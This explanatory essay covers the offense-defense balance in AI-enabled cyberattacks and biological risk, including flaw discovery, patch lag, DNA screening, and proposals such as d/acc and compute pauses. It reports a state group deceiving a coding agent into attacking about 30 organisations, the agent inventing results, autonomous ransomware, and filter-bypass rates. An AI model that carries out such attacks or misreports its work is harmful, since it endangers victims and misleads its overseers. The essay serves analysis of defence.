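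Nuclear weapons illustrate his point well. They gave attackers of cities the largest advantage they have ever had, but on a graph of deaths in war the period since then looks peaceful, probably in part because of deterrence.

O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage may be enough, because a people who have been wiped out gain nothing if their conquerors later face an equal opponent. An AI system might not need protection from its own weapons as a human invader would. If it no longer depended on people, it could poison the air without harming itself. This is speculative, but Tabarrok's explanation depends on attackers also having to be defenders, and this attacker would not have to be one.

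His remaining argument is that the worst wars have become deadlier. In the data that Tabarrok used, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several did in each century afterwards. For someone worried about global catastrophe, the extremes matter more than the average. But one reader pointed out that wars in the 1600s could be just as destructive for the countries that fought them, whereas by 1914 a single war could involve much of the planet, so the trend may come from wars spreading further. O'Keefe called this a good point. It weakens the evidence that weapons have become more destructive relative to defences, but the world is still more exposed to a global catastrophe when one war can involve so much of it.

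Tabarrok's follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, makes an argument that holds up better. When the price of oil doubles, he writes, energy bills do not double, because people switch to other things. Similarly, a new weapon's effect looks largest before anyone has reacted to it. If killer drones became common, for example, people would go outside less. This is a sound objection to forecasts that change one technology and hold everything else fixed. But staying indoors is itself a loss, even if it prevents deaths. To adapt, people also need time and something to switch to, and an attack that kills a tenth of humanity within months might leave them neither.

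### Whether people can choose the balance

If the balance depends on which technologies exist, people might be able to shift it by choosing what to develop first. Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk, and speeding up those that reduce it. The order can matter even if everything gets invented eventually. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it arrives a year before the disease than a year after.

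Buterin based a political proposal on this idea in *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023. He called it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, although the "d" also stands for "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". He wanted people to build protective technologies without giving more power to a central authority. His favourite example of an easily defended place is Switzerland. He argues that it could safely leave much of its government to cantons and referendums because its mountains make it hard to invade.

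Buterin applies the principle to physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. For instance, he thinks most of the deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so he wants tools that help people live without those chains. He separates computer security from information because people easily agree that someone emptying a bank account is the attacker, but find it much harder to agree on who is spreading falsehoods. He admits that classifying technologies by whether they favour offence or defence will be imperfect. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring offence and nuclear power as neutral, although both can depend on the same enrichment plants.

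Because he dislikes central control, he did not propose that one trusted organisation should build advanced AI. In nine small Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather see a single group monopolise AI with a decade's head start or see everyone wait ten years. The majority preferred to wait in all nine. The polls are weak evidence of what the public wants, but they suggest that it would be hard to find a group that people trust to control AI.

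The 2023 essay offered little on slowing dangerous work, which is half of Bostrom's principle. Buterin (2025) acknowledged this a year later in *d/acc*. The objection he found most compelling came from people who expected AI to match humans within about three years and far surpass them in another three. They argued that this would leave no time to build the defences, so governments would have to slow the threats as well.

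His preferred answer was legal liability, which would let victims sue the users of an AI system and, where users can't pay or can't be found, the companies that deploy or develop it. He also suggested making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. In the flaw example, this would raise q, because owners who left known flaws unpatched might have to pay for the harm. But liability works best when the courts still function and the defendant can pay, which might not be the case after a global catastrophe. Buterin conceded that liability would not restrain armies, which he considered the most likely source of an AI disaster.

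If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. The plan does not fit easily with his distrust of central authority, since any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The plan would also take computing power away from defenders.

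Such a pause would help only if people used it to catch up on repairs. In the flaw example, if the pause held p at 0.5 while defenders raised q from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of open flaws would fall from 37.5 to 27.5. If q stayed the same, the pause would only postpone the rise. Buterin regards both liability and the chip plan as stopgaps that give the defences more time, because he expects anything that needs a supercomputer now to be possible on a laptop in about five years.

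*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay from the blog The Course Correct, disputes the assumption that there is a single balance to shift. Before 1914, many leaders wrongly believed that new technology favoured attack, a belief historians call the "cult of the offensive". The essay warns of a "cult of the defensive" today, in which people expect innovation to replace diplomacy and law enforcement. It uses the term "naive defensive acceleration" for the view that safety depends mainly on speeding up defensive technology.

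Its main example is a pair of imaginary rivals, Countryland and Nationplace. Nationplace is mountainous, so Countryland would have to spend three times as much on an attack as Nationplace spends on defence, a ratio of 3:1, which favours the defender. But Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its army for attack, so Nationplace would spend only a sixth as much to attack as Countryland needs for defence, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, which favours attack overall.

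Countryland and Nationplace are both better at attacking than defending, though Countryland is bad at both and Nationplace is good at both. So if either expects a war, it has a reason to start it. The essay notes that whether either does so depends on strategy and circumstances, which the arithmetic leaves out. Still, the example shows that Nationplace's strong defences are not enough to make the two countries safe from each other.

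Countryland could fortify its borders until an attack by Nationplace cost as much as the defence, which would change that ratio from 1:6 to 1:1 and the combined ratio to 3:1. But the essay adds a third country, Stateground, which secretly has biological weapons and has held back only because the disease might spread to its own people. Countryland's new walls make that spread less likely, which shifts the ratio between Countryland and Stateground to 1:50. The geometric mean of 3:1 and 1:50 is roughly 1:4, so the walls have left the three countries less safe as a group. The story is contrived, since walls seldom stop diseases, and the essay acknowledges that nobody has settled how to combine the ratios. An average is probably the wrong choice for global catastrophe anyway, because one very bad ratio may be enough to cause it.

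Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2021), in a paper Cunningham summarises, found that a large advantage for defenders is best and a moderate advantage for attackers is worst, worse even than a large one. When attackers have a moderate advantage, countries have to arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that do happen are longer and more destructive. A defensive technology that only reduces attackers' advantage from large to moderate could therefore do harm.

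These objections apply mainly to rivals that might each attack the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty rested on similar reasoning about shields. The objections apply less to terrorists or criminals. The Course Correct accepts that when a lone attacker uses a disease as a weapon, it makes sense to treat everyone else as the defender. Repairing a hospital's software does not threaten anybody. However, a government that repaired only its own country's computers might feel freer to attack another country's. If it published the patches, its rivals could use them too.

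## Software security: finding flaws and fixing them

The claim that AI also supplies the defence has more evidence in software than in any other field, because companies have begun to publish how many flaws they find and fix. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, better search tools helped the defender in the end only if the defender patched more than half of the flaws it found. AI has made searching much faster and cheaper, but patching has sped up mainly where the people who find a flaw also own the code.

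### The life of a flaw

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the usual stages of finding and fixing a software flaw. Someone, typically an outside researcher, finds the flaw and tells the company or volunteers who maintain the software. The maintainers confirm it, judge how serious it is, write a patch and test that it doesn't break anything. They release the patch with a public notice, usually an entry in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Everyone who runs the software then has to notice the entry, work out whether it applies to them, test the patch on their own systems and install it.

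By convention, the researcher publishes the details 90 days after finding the flaw or about 45 days after the patch, whichever comes first. The delay is meant to give people time to update. But attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was and try to exploit it before people install the patch.

### Finding flaws and turning them into attacks

In August 2025 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. However, patches in the contest only had to pass the organisers' tests, and nobody had to install them.

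Finding and fixing a flaw before the software is released is better still, because there is then no patch lag. Google used AI to do this with the database program SQLite.

The largest defensive effort began in April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was withholding from the public. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Within about a month, around 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to a progress report also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus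 4.6.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. The partners' figure comes from a survey of some of them, so it depends on what those companies chose to report.

Attackers can search in the same way. They also have to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw, and AI has improved very quickly at that. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave two models 250 attempts each at turning known crashes in part of Firefox into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines an intruder, and nobody has independently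 repeated it. The same article reports that Anthropic used AI to turn a known flaw in Linux into complete control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000. Defenders sometimes write exploits too, to show that a flaw is serious, but they don't need one to repair it.

### From a finding to a patch

Somebody has to check the possible flaws that a search tool reports. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 in open-source projects. Security firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 91% as real. The firms probably did not receive a random sample, so the share of real flaws among the other 21,119 may be lower.

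The model was much less reliable at judging how serious the flaws were. Of eight flaws that it rated critical and that later received a CVE entry, only one kept that rating after review. The maintainers of Temporal Server rated one of the others low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. Such information is hard to get from the code alone because it depends on how people set up the software. A maintainer who followed the model's ranking would therefore spend time on minor flaws before reaching serious ones.

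At that point Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

The gap had grown by the autumn. Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), written for VulnCheck, reports 37,966 findings as of 2 November, based on Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. The ledger listed 7,349 of them individually and marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) puts the number of reported flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed at 4,866. On those figures, they had fixed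 about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

That percentage is probably too low. Garrity found 442 CVE entries that he could credit to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and an entry normally appears along with the patch. VulnCheck sells a service that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, so it has a commercial reason to play down large counts. But even 442 repairs would be fewer than one for every ten reports. Some of the unrepaired reports may also not describe real flaws, since Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities and six described low-severity ones. The other nine were still awaiting assessment.

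Garrity also noticed that findings marked as duplicates had risen from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. He sees this as a failure, because other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. It is also some evidence against Rescorla's old argument that different searchers seldom find the same flaws. If defenders now rediscover one another's findings this often, attackers with similar tools can probably find them too. Repairing a flaw is then more valuable, and delay more dangerous, than if rediscovery were rare.

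Companies that search their own code have done better, since they do not have to persuade overworked outsiders to act. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The Glasswing partners' record is less clear. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws that the partners and Anthropic had found, with data from only 33 organisations. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the true share must be higher, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

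AI can write patches as well as find flaws. Google and Meta have used language models to repair flaws that automated testing exposed. Murphy and Stone doubt that this alone will make most organisations much safer, because writing patches was rarely the cause of delay. Google's flaw-hunting team says that suppliers met its deadline for fixing almost 97% of the previously unknown flaws it reported. Many attacks succeed long after the supplier has fixed the flaw.

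### From the patch to the machine

The most useful measurements of patch lag predate the AI models of 2026. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The security company Mandiant calculated that attackers exploited flaws an average of five days after the patch in 2023, compared with 32 days in 2021 and 2022. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, and most flaws are never exploited, but for those that are, organisations typically applied the patch several weeks after attacks began.

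AI will probably shorten the time attackers need even further. Public notices usually leave out the details needed to write an exploit, which used to give defenders some time. Murphy and Stone report that a researcher had OpenAI's GPT-4 study a patch and produce a working demonstration of the flaw. One of the two had a similar experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and exploited several serious flaws within hours using public information. Both models are now years out of date. Attackers can also use a patch to find similar flaws nearby. In July 2025, days after Microsoft announced a patch for its file-sharing software SharePoint, hackers working for the Chinese state began attacking a related flaw that the patch did not cover.

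A company can respond quickly to a software flaw and still be breached, as the credit-rating company Equifax was in 2017. On 6 March, the maintainers of software that Equifax used announced a serious flaw. Equifax's staff began patching at once and within days thought they had finished, but they had missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax did not notice them and shut the application down until 30 July. By then the attackers had taken the records of about 148 million Americans. An earlier audit had recommended a complete inventory of the company's systems and automatic patching, but Equifax had not finished either.

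AI could do this job well. A program that monitored the network and kept the inventory up to date might have found the forgotten application on the first day. It could also identify flaws that staff can ignore, such as those in features that are switched off. But each company's network is different, so somebody has to adapt the program to it and pay to keep it running.

### Who falls behind

Murphy and Stone call companies like Equifax "trailing-edge organizations". They use old software, have too few security staff and are slow to patch. Such organizations are common. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password. By contrast, companies like Google can use AI to search their own code and can deploy the repairs themselves. Most of the evidence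 that AI helps defenders comes from such companies.

Some organisations, such as hospitals, find it hard to install fixes. A hospital runs office computers, scanners, laboratory machines and patient records, often from different suppliers, and it cannot switch them all off for a few hours to update them. It may also have to wait for equipment makers to supply the fix. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, the underlying program was simple to repair, but companies that used it in their equipment had to add the repair to their own products and test them before customers could update. This took weeks, and products whose makers had gone out of business never received the fix.

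In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers around the world and demanded payment. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Some hospitals in Britain's National Health Service had not installed it, or ran versions of Windows too old to receive it, and they turned away ambulances and cancelled thousands of appointments. The attack did so much damage because so many organisations had left the same flaw unpatched. It was still far from a global catastrophe, and a good backup could restore anything it destroyed.

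Murphy and Stone argue that most badly protected organisations have escaped attack because criminals had too little time for them. If breaking into a small clinic costs $10,000 in a skilled hacker's time and is likely to bring in $3,000, a sensible criminal won't bother. If AI reduces the cost to $300, the clinic becomes worth attacking even though nothing about it has changed. AI may also make it harder to identify who carried out an attack, because investigators rely on attackers' habits, such as reusing the same tools or working at certain hours.

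Their conclusion that attacks will rise sharply is a forecast based on economic reasoning, and in 2025 they had little data to test it. The best objection is that AI will make protection cheaper too. They accept this for code, and they expect slow organisations to benefit indirectly when their suppliers release safer products. But a hospital that decides to modernise after an attack may need years to do it, and it will be competing for staff with everyone else who has just been attacked. Some of the harm from a hospital's carelessness also falls on its patients, when their records leak or their operations are cancelled.

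More scanning would not help much in such places. In July 2026 the security company Echo surveyed more than 80 senior American security managers, and 37% said the main obstacle to making their software supply safer was finding more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to spend money next on finding more flaws.

### What attackers have done with AI

Until 2025, criminals and spies mostly used language models as assistants, for tasks such as writing fraudulent emails or debugging malicious programs. In September of that year, Anthropic detected a more ambitious attack, which it disclosed in November. A group that the company attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state had persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that it was testing defences, and then used it against about 30 companies and government agencies. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the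 agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and people had to check the agent's reports because it sometimes invented results.

By the following summer, some attacks needed less supervision. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a July 2026 case as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself.

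Tests in simulated networks show the same trend. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and by May the success rate was 6 in 10. The Institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete is doubling every few months.

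These networks are weakly defended, so a model that can take over one of them might still fail against a well-run bank. The National Cyber Security Centre also found that AI attackers tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A bank with people watching its network could notice such an attack, but a clinic with no security staff could not.

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework, which none of its earlier models had reached. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and the company benefits when customers think its models are powerful, but the restrictions cost it sales.

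There is little sign that attackers are already exploiting the flaws AI has found. Garrity knows of attacks using only two of Anthropic's 442 catalogued flaws. In its wider count for the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. These figures are reassuring after the early panic over Mythos, but they don't test the forecast by Murphy and Stone, who expect attacks mostly on old flaws that people have failed to patch. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the espionage campaign also mostly used such flaws. They note that AI attackers have so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and have not got into well-maintained networks.

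### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic started with 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. With hindsight, this split of the money looks wrong, because most of it paid for the use of a model that was very good at finding flaws, when there were too few people to check and repair them.

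In October the company merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access. The broadest is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and regional hospitals and town water companies can apply. The middle level allows authorised test attacks. The highest is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and the US government helps to vet them. In Anthropic's own trials of a complex attack, the filters at the defensive level blocked 46 of 50 attempts, while those at the middle level blocked none and the model completed 34. So a company that runs a model on its own computers can, to some extent, give defenders more help than attackers, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. OpenAI plans to offer defenders looser restrictions through its similar programme, Daybreak.

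Open-weight models soon shortened the defenders' head start. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that it completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it. By then the strongest closed models were succeeding six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. In a test with 41 flaws in a browser engine, it never gained full control of the program, whereas the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results from those models.

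Three months is enough for a browser maker, which can write a patch in two weeks and send it to users automatically. It is too short for an open-source project with thousands of unread reports, and much too short for a hospital waiting for a manufacturer to patch its scanner. The defenders who got the model first were mostly those who could already patch quickly.

Governments can also take early access away. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They suggest keeping open-weight models as a backup. That would protect a defender from being cut off, but attackers can also use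 any model released this way.

### Attack and defence in the same contest

Happe and colleagues conclude that AI agents favour attackers in the short term, even if the technology later makes good defence available to more people. Their reasons are that attacks are becoming cheap, launching them takes less skill, and defence already cost more than attack. Anthropic similarly describes what it calls an interim period, in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

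The main experimental evidence on the other side comes from *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents attacking and defending at the same time. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to break into the opponent's, both running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent knew only the other machine's address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services stopped working.

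Across the 46 team entries, the result depended on what counted as a successful defence:

| Outcome | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patched a flaw and kept its services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders were significantly more likely to patch a flaw than attackers were to get in, but the difference disappeared once defenders also had to keep their services running. The defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Hospitals also worry that patches will break something, which is one reason they test them for weeks before installing them.

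Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter results as near parity, which is a stronger claim than their data allow. With so few matches, the attackers' success rate could have been anywhere from 22 percentage points higher than that of defenders who kept their services running to 14 points lower. It is also strange to compare the strictest measure with break-ins. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of those counted as complete defences, because on the rest the defender had either patched nothing or interrupted a service. Many machines stayed safe because the attacker was not good enough or ran out of time, and a better attacker might have got into them.

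There are other reasons for caution. People had to redirect the agents, the machines varied in difficulty, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software they were testing. Claude Sonnet 4 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, although better models would help the defending agent too. The largest difference from real life is that the defender could change its machine immediately, so the contest cannot show whether attackers gain from patch lag. It does show that AI gives the attacker no automatic advantage when both sides have the same model and can act equally fast, which makes the delays outside the contest look even more important.

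### What could tip the balance

Andrew Lohn (2025) collected the arguments for both sides in a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and considered how more capable AI would strengthen or weaken each one. He found no single answer, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. For example, a spy who wants to stay hidden for a year needs different things from a criminal who wants a ransom within days.

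Lohn thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if it can reliably do the work that now overwhelms them, and if they can keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Defenders own the network, so they can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. A hospital might require a second login for patient records and keep its scanners on a separate network. An intruder who got in through an unpatched office computer would then need longer to reach the records or scanners, giving the hospital more time to notice. Anthropic recommends several measures like these because they do not depend on any one patch arriving in time.

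The way people adopt AI could instead help attackers. AI components have weaknesses of their own, and an assistant with access to every department's files would be a much more valuable target than any one department. Lohn also warns against removing manual controls. After WannaCry, hospital staff could fall back on pen and paper, but that would be harder in a hospital where software had replaced the people who knew how to run things by hand.

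AI will also change how much software there is to defend. Murphy and Stone expect AI review to reduce the flaws per line of new code, but they do not claim that the total will fall. If AI halved the flaws per line while helping people write three times as much code, there would be 50% more new flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about programs written with AI by people who cannot judge the result, and about attackers who plant malicious code in public collections for AI agents to copy. Old code, which hospitals mostly run on, will remain a problem for longer, because in 2025 AI systems were still considerably worse at reworking it than at writing new code.

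## Disease: where attack may be easier than protection

When a company repairs a flaw in a program, it can copy the repair to every machine for almost nothing, even if hospitals are slow to install it. Protecting people with a vaccine is harder, because a factory has to make each dose, and somebody has to get it to a clinic and persuade a person to take it. A virus makes its own copies, and the people it infects carry them to others.

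### Why a pathogen has a head start

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives this asymmetry as one reason biology worries him more than any other misuse of AI. He writes that pathogens spread by themselves, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. He expects much of the damage to come before they manage this, so he would rely mainly on preventing attacks. According to The Course Correct, people who work in biosecurity often describe their field as "offense-dominant".

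Suppose 100 people have caught a new disease, the number doubles every five days, and nobody changes their behaviour. Infections will reach 6,400 after a month, about 410,000 after two months and about 26 million after three. A response that would have been more than enough in the first month would have little effect in the third.

AI adds to the problem because the same advice could help attackers more than defenders. Knowledge is much of what a would-be attacker lacks, whereas defenders mostly lack factories, trial volunteers and public trust. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. That supports the argument that whatever helps attackers also helps defenders, though not necessarily as much.

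Disease is still a poor weapon for most purposes because attackers cannot aim it and may catch it themselves. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that terrorism is rare because most people don't want to do it, and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise.

Amodei thinks people have been protected until now because those with the skill to make a pathogen have rarely had the motive to use one. They have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose. One exception was the American biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, though anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, as well as money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed before it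 released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei fears that AI will give the necessary skill to people who want to carry out such attacks.

He concedes that such people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, and he thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes possible. But he argues that, with millions of people using AI over several years, one determined attacker would be enough. There is some evidence that violent groups will use whatever AI they can get. The Irish Times reports University of Cambridge research that found the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had used several companies' chatbots to help design explosive devices. However, explosives are much easier to make than a contagious disease.

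### What AI adds for a novice

The best evidence on how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that stood in for making a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. The models' safety filters were off, and those judging the results did not know who had used AI.

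The main test was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers then pooled the evidence from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. The group with AI also got further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Participants with AI succeeded about six days earlier at growing cells, the task where it seemed most useful.

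Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is reasonable if "large" means tripling the success rate or more. But if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and practised forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both the novices and the AI.

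The trial also left out some of the difficulty of a real attack. Participants did not have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the tasks into one project. Real attackers would have to do all of that in secret, but they could take longer than eight weeks and might be more skilled than a first-year student.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that in tests on computers, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On one set of virology questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and recent models working alone between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. So the novices did not make use of much of what the models could do. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, describes the trial as a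 check on whether such high scores carry over to practical work.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and doing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. But Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. An analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

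The difference affects how long the result will last, because a better model will make fewer mistakes but will not give anyone steady hands. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are now more than a year old and several generations behind. No comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared. The trial is therefore good evidence that chatbots did not turn novices into virologists in 2025, but weak evidence about what they can do now.

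AI companies have had to act without waiting for better trials. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. Failing to rule out help is a weaker finding than showing that the models would help. Amodei makes a stronger claim, that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Doubling falls inside the interval that Hong and colleagues found for a typical task and tripling falls just outside it, although the company and the trial measured different things.

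Anthropic sets and applies its own thresholds for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, with a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it judged that its models had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It also warned that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and Amodei worries that competitors will remove theirs to save money.

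Specialised models may matter more than chatbots for novel pathogens. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute said AI had helped to write complete working genomes for 16 viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and doctors might one day use similar ones against infections that resist antibiotics. Expert laboratories built and tested the viruses, and making one that harms and spreads among people is much harder.

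### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Synthetic DNA is the closest thing in biology to enriched uranium, because an attacker may need it and a supplier can refuse to sell it. According to Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, responsible suppliers use software to compare each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, the company investigates the customer and the purpose of the order before deciding whether to make the DNA.

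Gammack runs such a company and wants the government to make screening compulsory, partly because suppliers that skip it can take business from those that don't. Gammack has a commercial interest in this, but there is evidence that voluntary screening has failed. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

AI also threatens the matching software, because a redesigned protein may still do harm while looking unlike anything in the database. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used freely available design software to rewrite toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the programs' makers on a fix. Afterwards, the programs caught on average about 97%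 of the versions most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful.

The case is encouraging because defenders found the weakness first and largely fixed it within the existing system. But better screening software doesn't help if a supplier does not screen its orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that should lead more suppliers to do so. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must check their customers, screen orders above a minimum length and report suspicious ones. The policy also requires benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. A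 researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

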